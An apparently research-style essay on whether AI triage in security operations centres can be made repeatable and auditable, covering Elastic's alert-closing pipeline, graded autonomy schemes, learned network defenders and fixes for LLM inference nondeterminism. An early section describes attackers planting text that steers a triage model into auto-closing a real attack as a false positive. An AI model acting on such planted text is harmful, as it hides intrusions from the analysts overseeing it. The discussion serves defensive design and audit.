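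Elastic's own security team also uses deterministic checks in triage, mostly before the model runs. For alerts about IP addresses, Elastic runs up to 16 fixed queries to check whether the address belongs to the company's known infrastructure. One query looks for a login from the same address in the past 24 hours that the login service Okta rated low-risk. If it finds one, the system closes the alert without using a model. In another post, Elastic's rule is not to use an agent when a predictable query with one or two changing values can answer the question.

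When the queries don't settle an alert, the system collects background from more than 20 data sources and gives it to a language model. The model must label the alert a true or false positive, with high or low confidence. The system closes high-confidence false positives and opens a case for everything else. Specialised models then add evidence to the case but are instructed not to judge the case. A final model reads the whole case and gives a verdict, and the system again closes high-confidence false positives.

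Elastic says the pipeline has cut a 30-minute manual investigation to under three minutes, but its post doesn't include an error rate for the automatic closures.

Even the fixed queries can go wrong, because an intruder working from an employee's compromised laptop may share an internet address with that employee's legitimate login. But an auditor with the stored logs can rerun the query and find the faulty assumption. Closures based on a model's verdict are harder to audit. Ordinary code reads the first line of the model's answer and closes the alert if that line labels it a false positive with high confidence. That step is deterministic, but its only evidence is the model's verdict, so rerunning it can't reveal that the verdict was wrong.

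An attacker could exploit this by planting text that gets the model to write the required words. Elastic claims that one of its models is safe from such manipulation because it has no tools and works only from the data it receives. Without tools, the model can't run commands for the attacker, but its conclusions still go to the next model, so an attacker who changes them may change the verdict.

One response is to apply the deterministic check to closures too. The policy could forbid the model from automatically closing any alert about a server that holds customer data. Elastic also sells a triage product, AlertZero, in which automatic closing is off by default. Elastic says that once a customer turns it on, it closes only false positives above a confidence threshold the customer sets. That threshold still depends on the model's own confidence score, while rules based on independent facts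 give analysts more work. In a SOC that closes 10,000 alerts a day, deferring 5% of closures creates 500 reviews, which would take analysts 250 hours a day at Elastic's figure of 30 minutes each.

Spot checks can take less analyst time, because the SOC chooses how many alerts to review, but they catch repeated mistakes better than single ones. If the gate sends one closure in twenty to an analyst at random, a single dismissed attack has only a 5% chance of review. If the model dismisses the same kind of attack twenty times, the chance that an analyst reviews at least one is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

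Elastic also points out that each automatic closure leaves a reason and a note that analysts can review at any time. These records help an investigator who already suspects a mistake, but they don't show which of the thousands of closed alerts to open.

The gate is designed to control a model's actions rather than improve its triage. The case for it as containment is strong, because a few written rules limit what a misled model can do. But in a SOC, an intruder may gain more by persuading the model that an attack is harmless than by getting it to isolate laptops, and the gate doesn't limit that damage. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after such safeguards. To find out how large that risk is, a SOC has to test the model's verdicts on alerts whose correct answers it already knows.

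## The case for adaptive judgement tested by results

A security operations centre that tests its model on known alerts may decide that good results are reason enough to trust it, whether or not the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The argument is that attackers change their methods to get past defences, so software has to handle events that nobody planned for. On this view, the software should gain authority by being right about those events, starting with reversible actions.

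### The vendors' case against playbooks

The security company SentinelOne made this case in a 2026 Help Net Security announcement, *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*. It describes playbooks as fixed decision trees that "break the moment reality diverges from the script". Its product, Purple AI, chooses each step based on what the investigation has found so far.

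Suppose the playbook for the laptop alert emails the laptop's owner to ask whether she installed the unknown program, and closes the alert if she says yes. An intruder who also controls her mailbox can answer for her. An analyst who had noticed a strange login to that mailbox would phone her instead, but the playbook has no branch for this. Someone would have to think of that branch, add it, and keep it up to date along with all the others. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) describes this kind of upkeep as difficult and slow now that networks change quickly.

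Adaptive systems may also examine more alerts. SentinelOne claims that Purple AI carries out more than 8,500 critical investigations a day and examines nearly three times as many alerts as analysts reach by hand. Without the software, an alert often goes unexamined, so even a less accurate system can catch more attacks. Suppose a week's alerts include ten real attacks. Analysts who examine a third of the alerts and recognise 95% of the attacks they see will catch about three. Software that examines every alert and recognises 80% of the attacks will catch eight. The real gap is probably smaller, since analysts start with the alerts that look worst.

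*I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, a 2026 Help Net Security article from Exaforce, another vendor, describes how customers come to trust such software. Customers first let it investigate and recommend, with a record of every step, and then let it act alone on the kinds of alert where its conclusions have held up. Exaforce says one customer, Invisible Technologies, cut its average investigation time by 95% and saves the work of more than six full-time employees each month.

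All of these figures measure volume or speed. Neither company gives the share of its verdicts that were wrong, which is the most important figure for a case based on results. Exaforce suggests useful questions for buyers, such as what the software does when a data source goes missing or the evidence conflicts. A SOC can test this itself by deleting the login records from some old alerts and checking whether the verdicts become less certain. Eilertsen and colleagues' baseline test showed that they may not.

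### Authority by degrees

The developer of Vyrox also thinks software should earn its autonomy, but in *Deterministic, or It Doesn't Ship* it does so by being "boring and verifiable first". Zeltser's *The Security Autonomy Matrix* offers a scheme in which software earns autonomy through its track record. For each kind of work, the organisation records how independently the AI may act, who answers for its actions, where a person can intervene, what harm could still happen, and when the permission expires. The scheme has five levels of independence:

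| Level | What the AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | All the work |
| L1 | Recommends and drafts | Performs every action |
| L2 | Acts after approval | Approves each action |
| L3 | Acts within set limits | Handles exceptions |
| L4 | Acts alone | Audits afterwards |

The AI can have a different level of autonomy for each class of action, because some mistakes are easier to undo than others. Zeltser's classes are reading data, making reversible changes (Write), sending messages outside the team, spending money or other resources, and destroying something (Delete). Isolating the laptop is a Write, because the AI can reconnect it. Killing the unknown program is a Delete, because it wipes the program's memory, which may be the only evidence of what the program did. A SOC might therefore let the AI isolate laptops on its own but require approval to kill programs.

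In Zeltser's sample entry for isolation, the AI starts at L2. After a quarter of accurate isolations, it can move up to L3, where it may isolate up to five workstations per incident if the detection is high-confidence. Isolating a server still requires approval. Two false isolations in a quarter are a signal to return the AI to L2. The AI also returns to L2 when the permission expires, unless the person in charge renews it based on recent performance. These limits depend on the AI's measured results, although a policy gate could enforce all of them.

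A quarter without mistakes is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the AI isolated 60 laptops and was right every time, the SOC can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 4.9% (1 − 0.05^(1/60)). An AI with a 2% error rate would have a clean quarter about 30% of the time. At L2, the analyst also rejects bad proposals before they take effect, so a low number of false isolations may reflect her care rather than the AI's accuracy. The SOC should therefore also count the proposals she rejects.

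Closing an alert would also be a Write, since the AI can reopen it. But Zeltser points out that people can recover from a wrong Write only after someone notices it, and a wrong closure may go unnoticed until the intruder has done the damage. Zeltser also asks whether a person can undo an action faster than the harm spreads. By that test, closing an alert needs tighter control than isolating a laptop, even though isolation looks more drastic.

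Zeltser also warns that when an AI reads text an attacker could have written, the organisation should keep high-impact actions at L2 or below, or tighten their limits. This warning applies to nearly all the AI's work in a SOC.

### Three meanings of "adaptive"

"Adaptive" can refer to at least three abilities, which affect repeatability in different ways. One is updating from new data. *The Road of Adaptive AI for Precision in Cybersecurity* (Garg, 2025) distinguishes changing the model's input from changing the model itself. When a threat-intelligence list gains a domain, or the software retrieves a new security warning and adds it to the model's input, the looked-up state *s* changes. When developers train the model on recent attacks, the version *m* changes.

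The equation y = f(x, s, m, r) covers both cases. The system may judge the laptop alert differently in June than it did in May, but an auditor who restores May's list, model and any random draws will get May's decision.

Another ability is choosing steps based on context, which SentinelOne contrasts with following a playbook. A program can be written to check the mailbox only if an earlier query found a strange login, and it will make the same choice every time that query returns the same reply. With a learned model, *f* has far more possible paths than a playbook, and nobody wrote most of them out in advance. But if the model gives the same output for the same inputs, then the same alert, replies, model and draws still produce the same path, so flexible investigation is compatible with determinism.

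"Adaptive" can also describe a system that explores at random, trying actions that don't currently look best in order to learn what happens. In a live network, this could mean leaving an intruder connected to see what he does next, so developers normally do it in simulators. Exploration depends on *r*, and a recorded seed makes it repeatable too. Its purpose is learning, unlike random choices meant to make the system harder for attackers to predict.

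### The cost of keeping every version

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a SOC that retrains monthly and keeps every version adds 168 gigabytes a year. The facts the system looks up can take more space. If the replies to its queries total 200 kilobytes per alert, 10,000 alerts a day produce about 730 gigabytes a year. Storing this much data is affordable, but someone has to build software that captures all of it. Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, observes that existing monitoring platforms log what an agent did but can't reproduce the run.

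Storage becomes a serious problem if the model learns from every alert, because saving 10,000 versions a day would take up 140 terabytes. The SOC could instead store one copy and every update in order, but rerunning a decision from the end of the month might mean repeating 300,000 updates exactly. In practice, a SOC that wants repeatable decisions has to update its model in batches and control who can release a new version.

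Retraining in batches delays learning. If the SOC retrains monthly and tests each version for a week, the system may take about five weeks to learn from an attack method that appears just after the training data cutoff. Garg recommends further training monthly or quarterly, with tests to check that the model hasn't lost what it learned earlier.

Changing what the model sees is much faster than retraining it, since a new entry on a list can take effect within minutes. But Garg warns that attackers may publish fake advisories during a major campaign, which software may then retrieve and pass to the model. Garg expects retraining to be more resistant to fakes unless they are very common. Garg also describes the paper's analysis as subjective and based on experience at the company Averlon.

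Frequent updates also weaken the track record this position depends on. Zeltser says that a significant change to the model should reopen its permissions, because it earned them under the old version. If the AI isolates 60 laptops a quarter and gets a new version each month, each version has a record of only about 20 isolations. Even if all 20 were right, the same 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 14%. If the system changed every day, each version would average less than one isolation.

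The SOC can partly make up for this by comparing each new version with the previous one on old alerts before release, which is much easier if both are deterministic. People who trust results therefore have their own reasons to want some of what the strict camp demands.

### Learned defenders in simulated networks

Research on learned network defenders gives some idea of how adaptive systems cope when attackers change. Most of it uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and learns from the scores. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say they know of no defender in production use that learned its responses this way. The evidence comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks.

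The CAGE challenges are the most widely used of these simulations. CAGE 2 has 13 computers in three subnets, and *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) notes that the defender sees only four bits about each computer. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) tested two learned defenders against altered attackers in this network, without retraining them. One of the defenders, from Cardiff, chooses between policies for different attackers. When it faces a slowed-down version of the Meander attacker, it chooses the policy for another attacker, B-Line, and "suffers immensely".

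The researchers' own defender, which works from a graph of the network, scored 50% better against a B-Line attacker that was 50% slower, though a slower attacker is also easier to beat. The Cardiff result is awkward for the vendors, who say playbooks fail when events don't go as expected, because a learned system failed in much the same way.

In CAGE 4, which is larger, five software agents defend an enterprise network for 500 steps against a scripted attacker. They lose points when users can't work or reach services, and when the attacker does damage. Doing nothing scores −6,592.68. Rice and colleagues reran two learned defenders that are available for others to test. KEEP averaged −191.34 and H-MARL Expert −131.34, both close to their published scores.

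The researchers then altered the attacker so that it took over computers faster and spent more time causing damage. KEEP's score fell to −1,115.65 and H-MARL Expert's to −842.76, about six times their losses against the original attacker. Rice and colleagues also wrote a fixed-rule defender that reads from the simulator which computers the attacker controls. Calculated from their figures, its score against the harsher attacker was about −275, far better than either learned defender's.

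The comparison wasn't fair, because the learned defenders had to work from incomplete observations. It still suggests that much of the difficulty is in locating the attacker, and that fixed rules may respond well once the attacker has been found. This gives some support for letting a learned model investigate while fixed rules control the response.

The same research shows that a learned defender's performance can depend on how it is made repeatable. KEEP picks each action at random, using probabilities it has learned. When Rice and colleagues made it always take the most probable action, its score against the original attacker fell from −187.32 to −552.22. Keeping the random choices and fixing the seeds avoided this drop, and runs with the same seeds matched to the last digit.

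Retraining had less predictable effects. The researchers trained KEEP from scratch three times with the same method, and the resulting versions scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. They also trained the released version further, in three runs, against a somewhat milder form of the harsh attacker. One run raised its average score against that attacker by 69.8 points, but the other two lowered it by 52.1 and 124.2 points. Three more runs against the full-strength attacker all raised its average score. An organisation that retrains its defender therefore can't assume the new version is better, even against the attacks it was trained on.

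Measuring results is also difficult, even in a simulator where every right answer is known. KEEP's average over 100 simulated attacks has a standard error of about 6.3 points, while only 4.65 points separate the top two entries on the leaderboard. A one-point penalty for each order to restore a computer makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss. The challenge's published reward tables omit this penalty, yet it accounts for about 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert, so choosing between them by score would mostly mean choosing the one that restores computers less often.

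### Locked and changing medical software

Medical regulators have also had to decide how to approve software that may change. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished "locked" algorithms from ones that keep learning with use. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time for the same input, according to Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019). All the machine-learning devices the FDA had approved by then were locked, including one that detects eye disease caused by diabetes.

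A locked algorithm is thus deterministic and has a fixed *m*. Akin Gump's *To Be or Not to Be That Is the Question* quotes the FDA's description of an adaptive algorithm as one whose output for the same inputs may differ before and after a change. Such an algorithm can still be deterministic between changes. FDA slides in FDLI's *The Unique Regulatory Legal and Practical Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) show a spectrum from infrequent updates by people to frequent updates by computer.

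In 2019 the FDA proposed a way to avoid a new review for every update. According to JD Supra, a manufacturer would submit performance objectives and a plan for changing the algorithm when it first applied for approval, and could then change the algorithm within those bounds without further review. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Continues Discussion of AI/ML Software Medical Devices* noted that manufacturers would report regularly on updates and performance. It added that preparing the plan might delay the first approval but speed up later changes.

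The final guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the idea of planning changes in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device, and the manufacturer doesn't have to submit again for each planned change.

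A SOC could ask a security vendor for a similar plan, listing which parts of the model may change and which tests a new version must pass. The vendor could then retrain the model without leaving the SOC to discover each change afterwards. The plan would also make it easier to apply Zeltser's rule that a significant change calls for a new review of the AI's permissions, because the SOC and the vendor could agree in advance on what counts as significant.

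The comparison with medical screening is weaker because attackers can adapt. An attacker may obtain the same security product and experiment until an attack gets through, whereas diabetic eye disease doesn't adapt to the software that detects it. A test set of past attacks may therefore represent next year's attacks badly, even if a medical test set represents next year's patients fairly well. Specialists can also examine the images in a medical test set, while a SOC may never learn which of its closed alerts came from real attacks.

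Planning ahead is also harder in security, because a SOC may need to respond within hours to an unforeseen attack method. It can handle some of these emergencies by adding facts to *s*, while keeping changes to *m* within the plan.

### Rare attacks and single decisions

Supporters of strict determinism reply that results on past alerts are weak evidence of how software handles serious intrusions, because serious intrusions are rare. Suppose one alert in a million comes from a serious intrusion and the rest are false alarms. Software that labels every alert harmless would be right 99.9999% of the time. A SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would see a serious intrusion about once every 100 days. To be 95% confident that the software catches at least 95% of them, the SOC would need to see it catch 59 in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05), which would take about 16 years.

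This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a track record, but it also applies to deterministic software. A fixed rule that always catches one intrusion may always miss another, and rerunning it on the first intrusion won't reveal that. Both kinds of software need to be tested on many different attacks, which a SOC can have its own staff or a contractor stage.

Determinism reduces the work of running these tests and comparing versions, because each attack needs only one run. But staged attacks may differ from real ones, so a good score is a weak reason to let software take catastrophic risks. Graded authority addresses this by keeping the most dangerous actions at L2. This guards against disastrous actions by the software, but not against severe attacks that it overlooks.

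The strict camp also objects that an average can't justify a single disputed decision. If the software is right about 99% of isolations, an employee whose laptop it isolated still doesn't know whether hers was among the 1% it got wrong. Redvia Systems, a small vendor of deterministic scoring software, says, "You cannot defend a decision your own tool cannot reconstruct".

Catching the error in Redvia's own example doesn't require a rerun, though. The company watched an AI security tool cite a vulnerability that didn't exist and attribute it to a well-known database, which anyone could have checked.

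Defenders of adaptive judgement can also justify a single decision by the evidence for it. In Exaforce's account of Invisible Technologies, the software traced suspicious activity on a cloud account to the internet address of a shared employee workspace. The team could confirm this itself, regardless of how the software had come to look for it. If the evidence doesn't support isolating an employee's laptop, the SOC can reconnect it.

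A wrongly closed alert is harder to correct, because the SOC will also want to know which other alerts the same version would wrongly close. To find out, it has to rerun that version on its stored alerts. If the verdicts vary between runs, a single rerun may miss some of those errors.

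## Whether a language model can be made to repeat its output

Most served language models don't repeat their output exactly, even at temperature zero, a setting at which they don't choose words at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

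All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Later splits produced the rest of the 80 distinct versions.

### How other people's traffic changes the text

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. So (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

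Real formats keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

A language model adds up thousands of products for almost every number it computes. On a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, small programs called kernels divide these sums among many cores and then combine the partial results. The kernels that compute a model's output almost always combine them in a fixed order. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that a model's output varies between runs because the cores finish in an unpredictable order.

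The order in which the server adds numbers depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests it processes together. With a large batch, a kernel can give each core complete sums to work on. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores, which changes the rounding. The server would repeat its output if it received the same requests at the same moments, but each user controls only their own requests.

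The batch size belongs in the state *s* in the equation y = f(x, s, m, r), although the system never looks it up and a customer of a hosted model can't see it. Suppose the model judged the laptop alert at 09:14 while the server was handling 40 other requests. That evening, an auditor can restore the alert, the threat-intelligence list, the clock and the model, but if the server is now handling only six other requests, its kernels may add the same numbers in a different order.

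A rounding difference changes the text only when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often near-ties occur at 2.6 million positions in the output of three models. At about 1% of positions, the top token was at most about 10% more probable than the second.

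Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text, so the outputs diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server receiving six requests a second. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference and had almost nothing in common after it.

Longer outputs vary more. If each token has a probability *p* of changing between runs, the probability that a text of *L* tokens changes somewhere is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ. With *p* at one in a thousand, a 20-token verdict changes 2% of the time and a 1,000-token explanation 63% of the time. Many of those changes affect only the wording. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a model answered 188 queries by choosing a software function to call. Changing the batch altered the call for only two queries.

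### Adding in the same order every time

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result doesn't depend on how many other requests share the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three kinds of language model operation that involve long sums. One of these is attention, which combines information from all the earlier tokens. An ordinary attention kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and leave them in one piece when it is busy. The batch-invariant version always divides them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman runs gave the same text.

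The kernels are slower because they do without optimizations that depend on the batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a standard server with one GPU took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, 62% longer than the standard server took. Thinking Machines Lab says it had not put much effort into speed.

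LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, adopted the method later that month. In tests with Qwen3-8B, deterministic mode took between 24% and 55% longer, depending on the length of the text and the attention software. The average slowdown for two of the three attention options was 34.35%.

SGLang also made random sampling repeatable. An ordinary seed is unreliable on a shared server because the random numbers a request gets can depend on which other requests are in the batch. SGLang accepts a separate seed for each request and calculates that request's random numbers from it, so the same input and seed give the same text even above temperature zero.

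LMSYS nevertheless recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At the time, the mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. The method had worked on Qwen3-235B, which is such a model, so the restriction came from SGLang's software rather than from the method.

Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow down everyone who shares the server. They measured a server generating 845 tokens a second for 10 ordinary requests and 931 for 11. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, all of them had to go through the slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415 tokens a second. They also found that the peak speed of Thinking Machines Lab's matrix multiplication kernel was 63% lower than the standard kernel's. Thinking Machines Lab had put the loss at about 20%, so the slowdown seems to depend heavily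 on the hardware and the size of the calculation.

### Checking the text after writing it

Gond and colleagues propose LLM-42, a system in which the server generates text with its fast, variable kernels and then checks the result. Suppose the first token of the answer to the laptop alert is "Escalate". The server can make this token repeatable by processing the prompt separately from other requests. It then uses the fast kernels to add "because the program".

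Next, the same model processes all four tokens again in a single pass. The server pads short text with dummy tokens so that this verification pass always handles the same number of tokens, which makes its kernels add numbers in the same order each time. The server then compares the token already written at each position with the one the verification pass produces.

If the verification pass also produces "because" but then produces "this" instead of "the", LLM-42 keeps "because", replaces "the" with "this", and discards "program". The fast kernels then continue from "Escalate because this". The server releases tokens to the user only after they pass the check. It also overwrites the fast kernels' stored intermediate values with those from the verification pass, because small errors in the fast kernels' values could affect later tokens.

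Every pass confirms at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck. Checking also takes fairly little compute, because a GPU can check many tokens at once much more efficiently than it can generate them one by one. The main design choice is how many tokens to check together. With 32 tokens per check, the server generated 6.8% more tokens than it delivered. With 256, it generated 46% more, because a single mismatch could waste far more work. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests in one pass.

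In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens a second, about 2% fewer than ordinary serving. Its overhead rises with the share of requests that need determinism. When all 4,096 requests in a set based on academic papers needed it, the server went back to correct its output 3,351 times and recomputed about 11% of the tokens. Even with every request deterministic, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one workload, where it was 6% slower.

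BlockLock, by Qi and colleagues, instead keeps the ordinary kernels and fixes the shape of the batch. It sorts requests by length, pads them to a standard width, and always processes the same number together. The contents of the other requests can change, but the kernels always receive a table of the same dimensions, so they add numbers in the same order.

In tests with groups of four requests, padding increased average response time by 5.4% to 6.9% on vLLM, another open-source serving program. vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubled response time. In one workload, however, the overhead of padding reached 43.5%. The guarantee covers only one fixed set-up, so to rerun an old request, an operator needs the same kind of chip, the same software and a group of the same size, although dummy requests can fill the other places.

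A SOC that runs requests one at a time on its own machine still has to test for repeatability. When Qi and colleagues sent the same prompt repeatedly to an otherwise idle H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, the text varied. At one step, a token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to swap the two best candidates. The cause was the default attention software, and the output was identical across runs after they switched it off.

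### What repeatability would cost a SOC

Suppose a SOC uses a small model on its own server to investigate 10,000 alerts a day, and the model writes 1,500 tokens for each, or 15 million a day. Writing them would take the server about four and a half hours a day at 931 tokens a second, and about ten hours at 415. This leaves out the time for reading the evidence, but the SOC could probably still use the slower kernels, perhaps by buying another GPU.

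Busy periods are a bigger problem. When Gond and colleagues sent SGLang 18 requests a second, 99% of them finished within 17.4 seconds in normal mode and within 71.1 seconds in deterministic mode. A spreading attack can set off many alerts at once, so the server would be slowest when the SOC most needed an answer.

A SOC can reduce the overhead of determinism by making only some requests deterministic. It might require repeatable output when the model decides whether to close an alert, but not when the model drafts a summary for an analyst. LLM-42 allows this choice for each request, while SGLang and vLLM apply their deterministic modes to the whole server. The SOC must choose in advance, though, because it can't make an answer repeatable after the model has given it.

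### Moving to a different chip

Even with the batch fixed, a rerun on different hardware can produce different output. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four sets of test questions, using three generations of Nvidia GPU with the same software and temperature zero. Depending on the model and the question set, between 31% and 100% of answers had different wording on at least two of the GPUs.

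The same language model can produce different outputs on different GPUs, mainly because the software uses different kernels for different chips and the circuits that multiply matrices round differently from one generation to the next. Nvidia doesn't document these differences. A SOC that replaces its GPUs after four years may therefore be unable to repeat earlier outputs, even if it has kept the model and all the software.

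An earlier remedy, LayerCast, does the calculations with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This makes the rounding errors much smaller, and at most 0.51% of answers differed in any of the 12 tests. But the chips still add in different orders, so some differences remained in five of the tests.

Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, avoids the undocumented circuits and uses a standard instruction that gives the same result on every chip that implements it correctly. It also sets the order of addition by the size of the calculation alone. With ReproFuse, the text was identical across all three GPUs in 11 of the 12 tests. In the remaining test, a single answer differed because ReproFuse doesn't replace the attention kernel.

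ReproFuse ran between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. That comparison understates the price of repeatability, because LayerCast is itself slow.

*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) argues that most users don't need exact repetition. The paper's system, HEAL, only tries to keep rounding errors below the level at which answers start to change. It increases the time per token by 70% to 120%, whereas using 32-bit arithmetic throughout makes generation 4.2 to 13.1 times slower.

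Measurements by Cooper and colleagues suggest that no level of error is completely safe. They found that the number of near-ties shrinks in proportion to the size of the gap, so cutting the rounding error to a tenth cuts the number of changed tokens to about a tenth, but never to zero. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the same output. Zhu and colleagues check whether the final answer stays the same, while Cooper and colleagues compare every token. HEAL may be good enough for a SOC that wants the same verdict nearly every time, but it wouldn't suit an auditor who treats any mismatch as a sign of tampering.

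Outputs can also differ between two chips for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. The standard prompt for Llama 3.2, one of the three models, includes the current date. When Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, the prompt changed, and this alone made up to 37.6% of answers appear to vary between GPUs. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware. Rerunning the laptop alert without resetting the clock would be the same mistake.

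### Whether integers solve the problem

Some vendors avoid floating-point sums by using integers. Bassill's *ai in cyber the long view from 2018* describes EmilyAI, a set of classifiers that triages alerts for Hedgehog Security's customers on the company's own hardware. In another post, Bassill says EmilyAI uses 8-bit integer arithmetic throughout and can reproduce an 18-month-old verdict bit for bit "on a different machine".

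The order of integer additions doesn't matter unless the total grows too large for the computer to store. But an 8-bit model also uses fractions. Its developers convert each weight to an integer between −128 and 127 and store a scale that converts it back. After adding up the products, the kernel multiplies the total by two fractions, the scale for the weights and the scale for the data, and has to round the result.

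Suppose the total is 347, the scales are 0.37 and 0.57, and the computer keeps three significant digits. One kernel multiplies 347 by 0.37 to get 128.39, which rounds to 128, then multiplies that by 0.57 to get 72.96, which rounds to 73.0. Another kernel might multiply the two scales first to get 0.2109, which rounds to 0.211, then multiply 347 by that to get 73.217, which rounds to 73.2. Each kernel gives the same result every time it runs, but the two results differ even though both kernels started from the same exact total.

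*The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) compared two kernels that vLLM can use for 8-bit models, CUTLASS and Triton, on the same GPU with the same model, prompts and settings. In tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each kernel repeated its own output exactly after a restart. But in comparisons with 8, 16 and 64 prompts, the two kernels didn't produce the same text for any prompt.

To find the cause, Chen gave both kernels identical integers from every layer of two models. The kernels' outputs never differed by more than the smallest step between neighbouring numbers in the 16-bit output format. These differences came from the scaling and rounding after the sum. As in the Feynman runs, they changed the text where two tokens were nearly tied.

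An operator may not notice when the kernel changes. vLLM chooses the kernel when it loads the model, based on the hardware and the settings, and records the choice only in a detailed log. Moving a model to another machine can therefore change its output even if all the files are the same. All of Chen's tests used a single GPU, so they don't measure how often output changes between machines.

Changing the model's weight scales can remove this disagreement with few drawbacks. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, rebuilt three models so that every weight scale was a power of two. Multiplying a binary number by a power of two is like moving the decimal point in an ordinary number, so it normally requires no rounding, and the order of the two multiplications no longer matters. The two kernels then gave identical text for all eight prompts with each model, whereas with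 the original scales their text had differed on every prompt.

The change had little effect on the models' perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, which changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%. An earlier attempt had increased perplexity by 157%, almost entirely because it changed the scales without recalculating the weights to match. Eight prompts on one GPU is a small test, but the arithmetic gives good reason to expect the result to hold for more prompts.

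Chen also tested whether engineers can show that two kernels are interchangeable by checking that their results are close. Chen introduced five kinds of scaling and rounding fault into a correct calculation. A set of checks that tolerated the smallest possible difference missed four of the five. The four missed faults never changed a result by more than that difference, so the checks couldn't distinguish them from legitimate rounding.

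Image classifiers resemble EmilyAI more closely than language models do, and the evidence from them is more favourable to Bassill. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran two 8-bit classifiers on two generations of Raspberry Pi, a small computer with an ARM processor. The two processors used different instructions, but each classifier produced identical outputs on both for all 500 test images.

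The same researchers explain why this can fail on some Intel-type processors. One older instruction adds products in pairs and can't store a result above 32,767. If both products are 20,000, it records 32,767 instead of 40,000, and a processor with a newer instruction gets a different total. EmilyAI's first classifier uses AMX, a recent set of Intel instructions. If Bassill reran it on an older server without AMX, the software might use the older instruction instead.

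Bassill's claim therefore depends on more than integer arithmetic. It should hold if the other machine has the same kind of chip and runs the same compiled model with the same kernels. EmilyAI stores a fingerprint of the compiled model with each verdict and fixes some of the kernels in advance, which covers much of what is required. Bassill says the deterministic kernels are less than 10% slower.

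A small difference may also matter less for a classifier than for a language model, because a classifier doesn't use its output to generate more output. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran a small image classifier in floating point and switched the software that executed it. All 1,000 outputs changed slightly, but the predicted labels stayed the same. A bit-for-bit check would have failed on all of them, even though a check that compared only labels would have passed.

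### Whether language models "structurally cannot" repeat themselves

Bassill also says that current language-model products "structurally cannot" give the same output twice for the same input. His post describes the situation in 2024, before Thinking Machines Lab published its kernels. Even then, "structurally" was too strong, because the variation came from how servers arranged the arithmetic, not from the models themselves. One of his reasons, random sampling, doesn't apply at temperature zero.

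In a later post, Bassill extends the claim to reasoning models, which have more chances to diverge because they write out long workings before they answer. Cooper and colleagues included an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model in their tests. Without correction, between 89% and 100% of its answers differed across the three GPUs. With ReproFuse, none differed on any of the four sets of questions. A reasoning model can therefore repeat its output exactly, even on different hardware.

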